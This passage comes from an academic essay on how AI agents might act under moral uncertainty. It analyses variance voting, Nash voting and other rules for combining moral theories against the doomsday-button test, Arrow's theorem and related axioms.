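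A more serious objection is that extra options can reveal how strong a preference is. Suppose two voters disagree about A and B. If one of them ranks five other options between A and B, and the other ranks none there, the first voter probably cares more about the difference. The economist Eric Maskin argues that Arrow's condition is too strict because it makes voting rules ignore this evidence. Under his weaker condition, the group's ranking of A and B may change if the number of options that some voter places between them changes. It must stay the same if every voter ranks A and B as before, with as many options between them as before. (Together with some other conditions, this singles out the Borda count, which scores options by their positions in each ranking.)

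Maskin's condition wouldn't allow a rule to respond to the doomsday button, because both theories rank doomsday last, so it never comes between switching and doing nothing. But his condition concerns only rankings, and the theories here also specify how large the differences are, so even the lowest-ranked option can be informative. With only two options and no common unit, we can rescale any theory's stake to 1, so the numbers don't show how strong it is. A third option provides a comparison. With ten people on the track, the utilitarian stake of 9 is about 3% of the gap between doing nothing and doomsday, while the deontological stake of 1 is 10% of the corresponding gap. One could conclude that the trolley problem matters less under utilitarianism.

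This seems a reasonable use of the numbers, but it doesn't justify treating the two boards differently. Under utilitarianism, doomsday is far worse than ten deaths whether or not the board has a button. The agent should use that fact on both boards if it is evidence about how to weigh the theories, and on neither if it isn't.

### The doomsday test

Ecoffet and Lehman trained agents on the classic layout with and without a doomsday button. Pressing it scores −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology. The agents never pressed the button, but under variance voting its presence made them do nothing in many cases where they would otherwise have switched. Under Nash voting, the button did not change when they switched.

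The earlier one-decision simplification shows the size of the effect. With three options, the variance is the sum of the squared differences between each pair, divided by 9. For utilitarianism, averaging over values of X from 1 to 10 gives

(27 + 86,737 + 89,401)/9 ≈ 19,574,

so the standard deviation is about 140. For deontology it is √((1 + 100 + 81)/9), or about 4.5. Without the button, the standard deviations were 2.6 and 0.5. The button therefore multiplies the first by about 54 and the second by only 9. Since variance voting divides by these figures, the utilitarian vote shrinks much more than the deontological one. The agent now switches when

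p · (X − 1)/140 > (1 − p) · 1/4.5,

where p is the credence in utilitarianism. The table gives the lowest credence at which it does so.

| People on the track | Variance voting, no button | Variance voting, with button | Nash voting, with or without button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.78 | 0.50 |

Across all combinations of credence and X, the button changes the agent's choice in about 30% of cases, always from switching to doing nothing. Ecoffet and Lehman also explain the effect in terms of voting power. Both theories now use some of their voting power to oppose doomsday, and utilitarianism uses more, so it has less left for the trolley decision.

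The ratio of the two standard deviations, which acts as the exchange rate between the theories, rises from 5.2 to 31. This is close to 30, the ratio of the two doomsday scores (−300 and −10). An option that is far worse than the rest accounts for nearly all of each theory's variance, even if nobody would choose it, so equalising the variances here amounts to assuming that doomsday is equally bad under both theories.

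The result depends on how each theory scores doomsday, so the test doesn't show that terrible options generally favour deontology. If doomsday scored −3,000 under utilitarianism, the agent would need 97% credence in utilitarianism to save ten people. If doomsday instead scored −100 under deontology, with the utilitarian score still at −300, 25% would be enough, which is less than the agent needs without the button. At a deontological score of about −58, the button wouldn't change the credence needed.

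The button's position in the gridworld should matter too. Q-values follow the shared policy, which never presses the button, so doomsday can add to the variance only in states where the agent could press the button with its next move. If the agent's usual path doesn't pass next to the button, the button should have no effect once the agent stops making random moves.

### Why Nash voting passed

With two theories and a single decision under an absolute cost, Nash voting is equivalent to My Favourite Theory, so adding an action changes the outcome only if the theory with more credence ranks it first. The doomsday button therefore doesn't affect the outcome, but for the same reason neither does the number of people on the track or the quality of a compromise, which makes Nash voting's success in this test less impressive.

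Ecoffet and Lehman speculate, without proof, that Nash voting satisfies IIA in general. The earlier example with three theories and four actions suggests that it doesn't. In that example, a theory with 40% credence favoured A, while the other two, with 30% each, favoured B and C respectively but rated D almost as highly.

If only A and D are available, the two smaller theories' voters do best to put their whole budgets on D, which wins by 0.6 to 0.4. If B and C are added, each voter may instead back its own theory's favourite, in which case A wins. Adding two actions that the agent doesn't choose has then changed its choice from D to A. This is the spoiler effect, in which similar candidates split the vote. D can still win in the other equilibrium, so whether the agent violates IIA depends on which equilibrium training reaches.

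### Deleting dominated options

The simplest fix for variance voting is to remove any option that every theory rates below some other option, then compute the variances from the remaining options. This would remove the doomsday option and restore the original boundary. But Ecoffet and Lehman point out that the doomsday option would return if the agent had even a small credence in a third theory that favoured it.

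Suppose the agent has 1% credence in such a theory, which is indifferent between switching and doing nothing and so casts no vote on the trolley. The other theories easily outvote it on doomsday. But doomsday is no longer a dominated option, so the standard deviations go back up to 140 and 4.5. To save ten people, the agent now needs 77% credence in utilitarianism rather than 37%. A credence of one in a million in the third theory would have almost the same effect, while a credence of zero would have none. It seems absurd for so much to depend on whether the agent entirely rules out a theory that it practically ignores. Continuity, one of Armstrong's basic axioms, requires that tiny changes in credence not produce jumps in how the agent combines the theories.

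Deletion also does nothing when no option is dominated. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give an example with three theories, R, S and T.

| Option | R (credence 0.4) | S (credence 0.3) | T (credence 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Each theory has the same variance across the three options, so variance voting compares the weighted sums, which are 0.9 for A, 1.0 for B and 1.1 for C. The agent chooses C. If we remove B and compute the variances from A and C alone, each theory's vote has the same size. S and T both prefer A, and together they have 60% of the credence, so the agent chooses A. The choice between A and C therefore depends on whether B is available, even though the agent doesn't choose B either time.

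Every narrow statistical normalisation has this problem, not just variance. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues show that they all give the same verdict when there are only two options. In this example, they choose B over A, C over B, and A over C. Whichever option such a method picks from all three, another beats it in a direct comparison, so the method can't always satisfy IIA.

### Counting only the actions the agent takes

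Ecoffet and Lehman mention another possible fix, computing the variances only from actions that the current policy takes, but leave it to future work. Since the agent never presses the doomsday button, the button would not affect the variances even if some theory favoured pressing it.

Taken literally, this can't work, because a deterministic policy takes one action in each state, and the value of a single action has no variance. The agent would divide every theory's values by the same tiny constant that prevents division by zero, so it would maximise expected choiceworthiness using the raw values, whose units are arbitrary.

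One could instead count an action if the policy takes it for at least one value of X. But this is circular, because the policy itself depends on which actions count. In the classic problem with 30% credence in utilitarianism, if switching and doing nothing both count, the agent never switches, since it would need 37% credence even with ten people on the track. Then only doing nothing counts, so the variances fall to zero and the agent goes back to the raw numbers. With those, it switches when more than 3.3 people are on the track, so both actions count again. This cycle would occur at any credence between 10% and 37%.

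Even ordinary variance voting can have a milder form of this problem. Ecoffet and Lehman constructed a small decision problem with two first moves, in which taking either one leads to variances that favour the other, so their algorithm cannot converge. They suggest that a policy of choosing between the moves at random might be stable.

Another possibility is to count any action that the agent would take at some set of credences. This would avoid the circularity, but if one of the theories favoured doomsday, an agent fully convinced of that theory would press the button. Doomsday would then count for everyone, as it did under the first repair.

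### Available options and possible ones

The third repair is to choose a normalisation set in advance and use it for every decision. Each theory then has a fixed weight, so an action's total doesn't depend on which other actions are available. The agent satisfies IIA for the same reason MEC does.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer a broad normalisation of this kind, partly because narrow ones lead to cycles. Their more important reason is that a broad normalisation allows some decisions to have higher stakes than others for the same theory. They would compute the variance within each menu the agent might face and average these variances, weighting each menu by the probability of facing it. They recommend this over pooling all conceivable options because, on many moral views, an option's choiceworthiness depends on which alternatives are available.

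This has nearly the same form as Ecoffet and Lehman's formula, which averages the variance over states, but the probabilities differ. Ecoffet and Lehman used a separate training run for each experiment, so the probability of having a button on the board went from zero to one. Adding the button therefore changed the normalisation set as well as the menu. An agent trained on an even mixture of the two boards would have one set of variances for both. In the simplified problem, it would need 77% credence in utilitarianism to save ten people, with or without a button. It would pass the doomsday test, but only because it would behave on the ordinary board in almost exactly the way that seemed wrong on the board with the button.

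So a fixed set makes the agent consistent but doesn't determine the right threshold, which depends on how often the agent expects to face a doomsday button.

| Share of decisions with a button | Credence in utilitarianism needed to save ten people |
|---|---|
| None | 0.37 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.40 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.52 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.70 |
| All | 0.78 |

Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of doomsday raises the threshold considerably, because variance squares the differences and doomsday is far worse than any other outcome. As with the range of X, a designer would have to estimate how often rare disasters happen before deciding what the agent should do in an ordinary emergency.

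Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that broad normalisation is much harder to use, because one often has little idea how an option compares with everything one might have faced. They reply that they are describing what makes a choice correct, not which rules people should try to follow. This is a fair reply for a philosophical theory, but a programmer needs numbers that the agent can compute.

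They also propose computing the variances using the agent's "fundamental prior", the probabilities it would assign before receiving any evidence. If the agent instead used its current beliefs about the menus it will face, the exchange rate between its theories would change whenever it learned something or made a decision. It might then choose an option knowing that it would later wish it had chosen another. The fundamental prior never changes, but it is hard to say what it is for a person, let alone for a neural network. A designer could approximate it by computing the variances once from a fixed library of situations. This would also remove the risk that the variances never settle.

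The theories would then have equal influence only on average over that library. In situations unlike those in the library, one theory might determine nearly every decision.

MacAskill and colleagues tentatively favour narrow normalisation. MacAskill and Ord also co-wrote the paper that defends broad normalisation, which suggests that they find the question close. For an artificial agent, the case for a fixed set of options seems stronger, since narrow normalisation leads to cycles and ignores stakes when there are only two options. The main disadvantage of a fixed set is that somebody has to choose it, but that choice is explicit.

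### Armstrong's axioms

A rule that can't satisfy full IIA might still ignore some kinds of irrelevant change. Armstrong, who developed his approach with Ord, Cotton-Barratt and MacAskill, proposes several axioms that require this. In his basic set-up, the agent chooses a complete strategy, which specifies what to do after every possible observation, and each theory is normalised over all available strategies.

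Utility reflection requires that reversing a theory, so that its best strategy becomes its worst, does not change the size of its normalised values. Cloning indifference requires that if every theory the agent takes seriously gives two strategies the same value, deleting one of them changes nothing.

Variance voting fails cloning indifference, as an example from MacAskill and colleagues shows. Four options score 18, 16, 6 and 0 under one theory and 10, 4, 4 and 22 under another. Both theories have a variance of 54. Suppose the agent notices two morally equivalent ways of carrying out the last option and counts them separately. The variances become 59.2 and 66.2, so the second theory loses influence. An agent with 39% credence in the first theory would choose the last option before the split but the first option after it.

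MacAskill and colleagues' remedy is to give each option a size, which they call a measure. If we split an option in two, the parts share its original size, and the variance stays the same. Ecoffet and Lehman's formula instead gives every action equal weight. Duplicates are common in a gridworld, since an agent in a corner has two moves that leave it where it is.

The two irrelevance axioms concern observations that make no difference to any theory. For example, a lamp might turn red or green at random before the agent faces the trolley. The agent then has new strategies, such as switching only if the lamp is red. Weak irrelevance requires that removing one colour change nothing if red and green are the only two observations the agent could make at that point. Strong irrelevance requires the same when the agent could also make another observation that does matter.

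The table shows which normalisations satisfy each axiom.

| Quantity made equal across theories | Utility reflection | Cloning indifference | Weak irrelevance | Strong irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Best minus mean | no | no | yes | yes |
| Mean minus worst | no | no | yes | yes |
| Average difference between pairs | yes | no | no | no |
| Variance | yes | no | yes | no |

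Variance satisfies the weak axiom because adding the lamp to a single trolley problem halves every theory's variance, so their relative influence stays the same. It fails the strong axiom when, for example, the agent is equally likely to find two people or ten on the track and the lamp comes on only when there are ten. The lamp then halves only the variance from the ten-person case, which makes up nearly all of the utilitarian variance but only half of the deontological variance, so utilitarianism gains influence. Although the lamp makes no moral difference under either theory, the credence in utilitarianism required for the agent to save the ten falls from 0.42 to 0.37.

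Ecoffet and Lehman's formula avoids this result because it computes the variance separately in each state and then averages, rather than computing one variance for all strategies. Dividing the case with ten people into a red state and a green one, each half as likely as the original, leaves the average unchanged. The same is true of the version that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer.

Range normalisation satisfies every axiom in the table, but it does no better in the doomsday test. Without the button, the average range is 4.5 for utilitarianism and 1 for deontology, so the agent needs 33% credence in utilitarianism to save ten people. With the button, the ranges are 299 and 10, and the agent needs 77%. Range normalisation also gives far too much power to theories that sort options into two extreme groups, as in the murderer at the door case. The axioms are reasonable requirements, but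 they don't cover the kind of irrelevance the doomsday button represents.

Armstrong doesn't require full IIA because it conflicts with his symmetry axiom, which says that strategies' labels shouldn't matter. The cycle involving A, B and C shows why they conflict. With two options, any theory that prefers A looks just like any theory that prefers B with the labels swapped, so symmetry gives them votes of the same size. The side with more credence therefore wins each comparison, and the comparisons form a cycle.

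The commenter who worried about rigging would rather give up symmetry, because real outcomes differ in how achievable they are and swapping their labels ignores that. Normalising over a fixed set gives up symmetry in this way, since it weights options by how likely the agent is to face them. The commenter also gives a reason to keep the set fixed. Before an agent knows which outcomes are possible, a plan to change the exchange rate between its theories depending on which are possible can be worse, according to every theory, than a plan to keep the rate the same.

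## Unanimity, and which properties exclude one another

The Pareto condition requires that if every theory prefers one action to another, the agent does not choose the second. This seems a minimal requirement for a voting rule, since an agent that violates it does worse whichever theory is right. Kenneth Arrow's theorem, as Ecoffet and Lehman word it, is that any deterministic voting system that satisfies Pareto and independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) is a dictatorship, in which one theory, fixed in advance, decides regardless of what the others prefer. They think this is why variance voting, which satisfies Pareto, had to violate IIA somewhere, as it did in the doomsday test.

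Taken literally, that is false, because maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC) is deterministic, satisfies both conditions and lets every theory count. Arrow's theorem has further conditions, and its implications for moral uncertainty depend on them.

### Arrow's theorem

Arrow considered a finite group of voters who each rank the same options, and looked for a rule that turns their rankings into one overall ranking. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets out, he proved that with three or more options no rule satisfies all of these conditions:

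- The rule accepts every possible combination of rankings.
- The overall ranking is always complete and never contains a cycle.
- If every voter prefers one option to another, so does the overall ranking.
- The overall ranking of two options depends only on how each voter ranks those two.
- No voter is a dictator.

Two voters and three options are enough to show why. Suppose the first voter prefers A to B, the second prefers B to A, and the rule puts A above B. By the fourth condition, it must do so whenever the two voters disagree in this way, wherever they rank C. Now suppose the first voter ranks the options A, B, C and the second ranks them B, C, A. The rule puts A above B, and it puts B above C because both voters do, so it must put A above C to avoid a cycle. But only the first voter prefers A to C, so by the fourth condition the rule must put A above C whenever the two voters disagree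 in this way. Repeating the step with the options rearranged shows that the rule must follow the first voter on every pair. A tie between A and B leads to the same result, because the same two rankings would still put A above C, and the rule would then have to follow the first voter on every pair, including A and B.

With more voters, similar reasoning shows that a group that can decide the ranking of one pair of options against everyone else can decide the ranking of every pair. If such a group is split in two, one of the parts has the same power. The whole electorate has this power by the Pareto condition, so repeated splitting ends with a single voter who has it.

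The argument does not assume that the rule treats voters alike, so it still applies when theories are weighted by credence. For any given credences, a rule that satisfies the first four conditions must follow the same theory in every decision, and My Favourite Theory is the obvious way to choose that theory.

The first condition matters here because an agent needs one rule for many situations, and the theories' rankings change from one situation to the next. Arrow imposed it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), because he wanted a procedure that people could adopt before knowing anyone's preferences. That reason may seem not to apply to a designer, who already knows what utilitarianism recommends.

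Restricting the rankings does help if the options can be arranged in a line so that each voter has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction. Majority voting on pairs then produces no cycles, and the median voter's favourite wins. The double trolley problem fits this pattern when more than two people are on the main track, with the options ordered as pushing the man, switching, and doing nothing. With only two theories, however, the median voter always holds the theory with more credence, so the result is again the same as My Favourite Theory.

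Giving up one of the other conditions can be worse. A rule that ranks one action above another only when all the theories agree never produces a cycle, but it can't rank the actions in a trolley problem where the theories disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions two rules that dropping Pareto would allow, but nobody would want an agent to use either, because one imposes the same ranking whatever the voters think and the other always reverses one voter's ranking.

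### From rankings to numbers

Arrow deliberately left out the strength of preferences. He thought there was no way to determine how much more strongly one person must want something to outweigh another person's wanting the opposite. The theories in the gridworlds do supply numbers for strength of preference, so one might hope the theorem doesn't apply to them.

Amartya Sen extended Arrow's framework to voters who supply numbers, and the impossibility remains if the numbers cannot be compared between voters. The fourth condition now requires that the overall ranking of two actions depend only on the numbers each theory gives those two. Suppose utilitarianism gives them −1 and −10. Rescaling can turn these, or any other two numbers in the same order, into 1 and 0. If rescaling a theory must make no difference, the rule can use only which number is higher. This is the same information a ranking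 provides, so Arrow's theorem applies.

Sen's version of the condition, like Arrow's, concerns changes in preferences, while the doomsday test changes the menu. The two are connected if the rule computes everything from the available options. With two actions available, each theory gives such a rule two numbers, and if rescaling those numbers doesn't change the rule's choice, the rule can use only their order. If the rule also satisfies IIA, the option it chooses from a longer menu must beat each of the others in a pairwise comparison, so its pairwise choices can't form a cycle. They therefore form a ranking that satisfies Arrow's first, second and fourth conditions. If the rule also satisfies Pareto, it must be a dictatorship.

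This is the result Ecoffet and Lehman need. It shows that variance voting can't satisfy IIA when the variances come from the current options, but it doesn't apply to MEC, because rescaling a theory can change MEC's verdicts.

### Where the exchange rate comes from

The conflict is therefore between IIA and freedom from arbitrary units. MEC uses the theories' units as given, so it satisfies IIA and stakes sensitivity, but multiplying deontology's numbers by ten can change the result. Variance voting prevents this by computing the units from the options, but it violates IIA because changing the options can change the units.

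| Rule | Pareto | IIA | Unaffected by rescaling | Stakes sensitivity | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEC with a fixed common scale | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Variance voting, current options only | yes | no | yes | not with two options | yes |
| Variance voting, averaged over an agent's situations | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Variance voting, fixed library of situations | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
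| My Favourite Theory | yes | yes | yes | no | no |

The rule with a fixed library has all five properties. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the rule uses information from outside the current decision. It violates Arrow's own independence condition. If utilitarianism's value for some remote disaster in the library changed, the agent might act differently at an ordinary fork in the tracks, even if both theories' values for switching and doing nothing stayed the same. Two agents with the same theories and credences could also make different choices in the same trolley problem because their designers chose different libraries.

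Violating Arrow's condition matters little, because the condition also rules out stakes sensitivity. The dependence on the library is more serious. Under MEC, someone has to choose an exchange rate between utilitarianism and deontology, and here someone has to choose the library of situations that determines the rate. The library is easier to discuss, because people can argue about how common doomsday buttons are, but the moral theories still don't determine what it should contain.

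### Nash voting and unanimity

Ecoffet and Lehman speculate that Nash voting satisfies IIA but not Pareto. They offer no proof, only the general fact that Nash equilibria can be inefficient and the observation that the doomsday button didn't affect their agents.

With two theories, one decision and an absolute cost, Nash voting satisfies both conditions, because the theory with more credence can always secure its favourite action. In this case it is therefore a dictatorship for any given credences, as Arrow's theorem leads one to expect. With three theories, Nash voting can violate IIA, as the spoiler effect example showed.

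It can also violate Pareto with three theories. Suppose each has a third of the credence, and all three voters put their whole budgets on pressing the doomsday button, which every theory ranks last. If one voter moved its third to another action, doomsday would still win by two-thirds to one-third. Since no voter can change the outcome alone, this is an equilibrium. It is unlikely, because a voter loses nothing by opposing doomsday and gains if the others ever vote differently. Some randomness in the votes during training should be enough to move the voters away from it.

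Inefficiency in longer episodes is harder to dismiss. Suppose an agent faces two decisions, two theories disagree about both, and each theory has a single voting budget to cover them. The first theory has 60% credence, with a stake of 10 in the first decision and 1 in the second. The second theory has 40% credence, with a stake of 1 in the first decision and 10 in the second. If each theory wins the decision in which it has the larger stake, each gains 10, rather than the 1 it would gain from winning the other decision.

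That worse outcome occurs with some probability in any equilibrium. Suppose the first voter never lost the first decision. If the second voter could always hold back enough to win the second decision, the first voter would do better to spend less on the first decision and sometimes win both. If the second voter won nothing, it would do better to spend its whole budget on the first decision. Neither situation is stable, so the voters must randomize, and sometimes the first voter wins only the second decision while the second voter wins only the first. Both voters would prefer to swap the two results whenever this happened.

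Ecoffet and Lehman therefore seem right that Nash voting can violate Pareto, but wrong that it satisfies IIA in general. Arrow's theorem does not imply that a rule that fails one condition satisfies the other.

### The proof for variance voting

Variance voting satisfies Pareto within a single state, and the proof is short. Suppose every theory gives action a a higher Q-value than action b in state s. The difference between the two actions' totals is

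Σᵢ Cᵢ · (Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, b)) / √(σᵢ² + ε).

The means cancel. Every theory with positive credence contributes a positive term and the others contribute zero, so a has the higher total and the agent does not choose b. The same argument works if some theories are indifferent, provided at least one theory with positive credence prefers a.

The proof works for any positive weights, however the variances are computed, as long as each theory has the same weight for both actions. But it assumes that training has finished, so that the Q-values are accurate and the variances have stopped changing. If the Q-values are wrong, the agent can respect unanimity at every step and still end up with an outcome that no theory favors, such as the pointless lie in the guard trolley problem.

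The result extends to a whole episode if the Q-values are accurate and the weights are fixed, because the agent then maximises a single weighted sum. A policy with a higher expected total under every theory would also have a higher weighted sum, so the agent would have learned that policy instead. This assumes that the credences stay the same throughout the episode, as they did in Ecoffet and Lehman's experiments.

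### When credences change along the way

Gustafsson shows what can go wrong when the agent learns something that changes its credences. In his simplest case, described earlier, the choice the agent faces depends on which theory a new argument favours, which is a strange coincidence. He therefore gives a second version in which the choice is independent of the argument.

An agent with equal credence in two theories is about to read an argument that will raise its credence in one of them to 60%. It then faces one of two choices, selected at random with equal probability. In either choice, going down is worth 6 under both theories.

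| | First theory | Second theory |
|---|---|---|
| First choice: go up | 7 | 1 |
| Second choice: go up | 1 | 7 |
| Either choice: go down | 6 | 6 |

Under My Favourite Theory, the agent goes up whenever the theory with more credence values going up at 7. If the first theory is true, there is a 60% chance that the argument will favour it. The agent then gets 7 or 6 by that theory's standard, which averages 6.5. If the argument favours the second theory, the agent gets 6 or 1, which averages 3.5. The plan's expected value under the first theory is therefore

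0.6 × 6.5 + 0.4 × 3.5 = 5.3,

and by symmetry it is the same under the second. Always going down has an expected value of 6 under both.

Variance voting also recommends the worse plan if it computes the variance from the two available options, because the theory with more credence then wins. Gustafsson shows that range normalisation and the Borda rule, a credence-weighted Borda count, fail for the same reason.

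The two theories in Gustafsson's case would still agree if they shared a probability. The first puts the chance that the argument will favour it at 60%, and the second puts that chance at 40%. At a shared probability of 50%, the agent's plan is worth 5 under both theories, and always going down is better under both at any shared probability between one in six and five in six. Unanimity that depends on different probabilities can be spurious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two men who both want to fight a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning.

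The agent could also avoid the problem by settling on a plan before reading the argument and then sticking to that plan. But it would then ignore moral evidence, which, as Gustafsson points out, hardly seems conscientious.

### Whether averaging over a policy is enough

Averaging the variance over both choices solves this example, as it did the simpler one. A stake of 5 with 40% credence outweighs a stake of 1 with 60%, so the agent always goes down.

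This works because averaging keeps the exchange rate between the theories the same in both branches. The chance of reaching a branch, multiplied by the agent's credence in a theory once it is there, equals its present credence in the theory multiplied by the chance of reaching the branch if that theory is true. An agent that maximises the weighted sum in each branch at a constant exchange rate therefore also maximises the weighted sum of each theory's expected value beforehand, so no other plan can be better under every theory. Gustafsson makes the same point about MEC, which avoids the problem as long as the exchange rates never change, even if they are arbitrary.

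Ecoffet and Lehman's program doesn't guarantee a constant rate, because the network that estimates a theory's variance takes the credences as an input and can learn a different average for each set of credences. This would do no harm in the example above, where the agent can face either choice at any credence. In Gustafsson's simplest case, however, an agent with 60% credence in the first theory only ever faces one of the two choices. A network trained on that pattern would learn the variance of that choice alone, and the agent would then go up in both branches, for an expected value of 3.4 instead of 4. Ecoffet and Lehman drew credences at random for each episode, so their network had no such pattern to learn, but the problem might return if a designer trained an agent on realistic sequences of moral evidence.

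It therefore seems safer to compute the variances once and keep them fixed as the credences change. Averaging over a policy helps only to the extent that it keeps the variances fixed.

Gustafsson also objects to rules that normalise over all the plans available at the start. He grants that range normalisation and the Borda rule would then recommend going down in both branches of his simplest case, as would variance voting. But what the agent ought to do in one branch would depend on the options in the other, which it can no longer reach. He finds this implausible and sees no reason why the starting point should have special authority over later choices.

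A library chosen independently of any particular sequence of decisions avoids that objection, because the options in one branch don't affect how the agent chooses in another. Gustafsson would probably still object, since he rejects the related proposal to use an agent's fundamental prior on the grounds that what someone ought to do now shouldn't depend on the probabilities she once assigned. This argument is somewhat persuasive for a person, but a designer has to put some exchange rate into a machine's program and can only decide how to choose it.

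His general argument resembles the reasoning behind Sen's extension. When an agent chooses between two options and cannot compare the theories' units, it can tell only that the theories disagree and that one has more credence. It is then hard to see what the agent could do except follow the theory with more credence. If unreachable options are irrelevant, it must do the same in every branch, which produces a plan that is worse under every theory. Gustafsson concludes that MEC with arbitrary but constant exchange rates may be the best available approach, unless rationality requires certainty about morality, which seems much harder to accept.

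### Credences that differ between actions

The proofs for variance voting and for constant exchange rates both assume that a theory has the same credence for every action being compared. Szabo and Modgil (2025) drop this assumption in *Accounting for Context*. They argue that an agent should trust a theory less when its verdict relies on calculations the agent can't do well.

Their example is a firefighting robot in a hospital, in a country under military blockade. The robot has time to save either the scarce insulin in the room on the left or the unconscious patient in the room on the right, but not both. Whether saving the insulin will save more lives depends on how long the blockade lasts, which a small robot with little time cannot predict reliably.

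Szabo and Modgil assign each pair of theory and action a factor between 0 and 1 that represents how well the theory's evaluation of the action holds up in the circumstances. In one version of their method, the agent multiplies its credence in the theory by this factor, then rescales the results so that the credences for each action again sum to one. The agent then has a separate set of credences for each room.

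They apply this to act utilitarianism, which evaluates each action by its calculated consequences, and two-level utilitarianism, which uses a rule where one applies and calculation otherwise. The initial credences are 0.6 and 0.4, respectively. Two-level utilitarianism has a rule about saving lives that covers the right-hand room, so its factor there is 1. Every other evaluation depends on calculation and has a factor of 0.1.

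| | Left: credence | Left: value | Right: credence | Right: value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.60 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.40 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Weighted sum | | 2.2 | | 2.61 |

Both theories prefer the left-hand room by one unit, yet the robot goes right. Szabo and Modgil prove that this can happen with a broad class of rules, including MEC. It requires that the method of adjusting credences can produce any set of credences, and that one theory rates the worse action higher than another theory rates the better one. A more cautious adjustment, which takes the minimum of the factors and the initial credence instead of their product, also belongs to this class, although in this example the robot would go left because that room would score 2.5 against 2.4.

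Szabo and Modgil defend the result as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within separate groups reverses in the combined data. They cite admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, where women had a lower admission rate than men overall but a higher one in most of the largest departments. Women's overall rate was lower because more women applied to departments that rejected most applicants. The robot's totals reverse similarly because the right-hand room gets most of its weight from the theory that gives higher numbers to both rooms.

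The comparison explains the arithmetic, but it doesn't justify the robot's choice. The departments' separate admission rates were better evidence of whether they treated women unfairly than the overall rate was. If the analogy holds, the separate theories' verdicts should count for more than the combined total.

The robot's choice also depends on each theory's zero point. If we subtract 3 from both of two-level utilitarianism's values, its preferences stay the same, but the totals become 1 for the left-hand room and 0 for the right, so the robot goes left. If the credences were the same for every action, adding a constant to a theory's values would never change the robot's choice. Szabo and Modgil's method therefore needs theories with a common zero as well as a common unit, and it can't be used for incomparable theories.

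Their worry about unreliable predictions is still reasonable. Both theories favour the left-hand room partly because the robot predicts that the blockade will continue, and agreement that relies on a shared bad forecast deserves little trust. But this is uncertainty about the facts, so the robot can include it in the values each theory gives the rooms. Suppose the blockade has an even chance of ending soon, in which case saving the insulin would be worth nothing. Two-level utilitarianism would then value the left-hand room at 2 instead of 4, below the 3 it gives the right-hand room. The theories would no longer be unanimous. With the original credences, the right-hand room would score 1.2 and the left-hand room 1.1, so the robot would go right without violating Pareto.

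## How other rules fare on the same properties

Maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC) and variance voting both add up scores, and most of their difficulties come from choosing the units. Several other rules need no such choice. Some use only each theory's favourite action or its ranking of the actions, some model the theories as bargaining, and some choose by lottery. Ecoffet and Lehman trained no agents on these rules, but their choiceworthiness values are enough to work out what most of the rules would do in the double and doomsday trolley problems, treated as single decisions. Below, p is the credence in utilitarianism.

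### The likeliest theory and the likeliest action

In both problems, My Favourite Theory gives the same results as Nash voting with an absolute cost. It never flips the switch in the double problem, and the doomsday button doesn't move its boundary from one half. The best defence of the rule is that the agent only has to know which theory is most plausible and what that theory recommends, and doesn't have to compare units between theories.

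But it requires a way to decide what counts as one theory. Newberry and Ord imagine someone with 90% credence in utilitarianism and 10% in ethical egoism, on which each person should do what is best for herself. If she spreads the 90% evenly over ten variants of utilitarianism, each gets only 9%, so egoism becomes her favourite theory. She may then have to do something she is 90% sure is wrong.

Gustafsson has suggested treating theories with comparable units as a single theory, which would reunite the variants if they are comparable. MacAskill and colleagues doubt that even closely related theories always are. Prioritarianism, for example, is like utilitarianism except that it gives more weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Both theories agree that saving two people of the same age is worth twice as much as saving one, but an exchange rate based on this agreement would depend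 on the people's age. Suppose a drug would give each person nine more years, and the prioritarian values a life at the square root of its length. One prioritarian unit then equals nine utilitarian units if the people are 16, and nearly twice as many if they are 64. An agent whose theories are all incomparable in this way could still follow a theory she has very little credence in, even if all the others oppose what it recommends.

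My Favourite Option avoids the problem by choosing the action most likely to be best. In the egoism case, an action that all ten variants recommend has a 90% chance of being best. With only two theories, however, this rule always gives the same answer as My Favourite Theory, including in both trolley problems.

The two rules recommend different dishes in Newberry and Ord's example of Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40% credence in a theory that permits only the pie, 30% in one that permits only the linguine, 10% in one that permits only the curry, and 20% in one that forbids only pork. My Favourite Theory recommends the pie, while My Favourite Option recommends the linguine, which has a 50% chance of being permissible. Newberry and Ord think the curry is probably the right choice, because it is the only dish that no theory strongly objects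 to, but neither rule takes the strength of an objection into account.

My Favourite Option also violates independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which My Favourite Theory satisfies. In the earlier example with credences of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, when only A and D are available, D has a 60% chance of being the better action, so the agent chooses it. When B and C are added, D is no theory's favourite and the agent chooses A. Under Nash voting this happened in only one of the two equilibria.

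### The Borda count

Another case from MacAskill and colleagues shows what is lost by looking only at favourites. Julia is a judge who is very confident that a man accused of murder is innocent. If she acquits him, a crowd outside will riot and several people will die. If she orders a retrial, a court will acquit him later, when a riot is much less likely. She has credence in three theories that only rank her options.

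| Theory | Credence | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 35% | Convict | Retrial | Acquit |
| Common-sense morality | 34% | Retrial | Acquit | Convict |
| Deontology | 31% | Acquit | Retrial | Convict |

Under both My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option, she should convict, even though she has 65% credence that convicting is the worst option and is certain that a retrial is at least second best.

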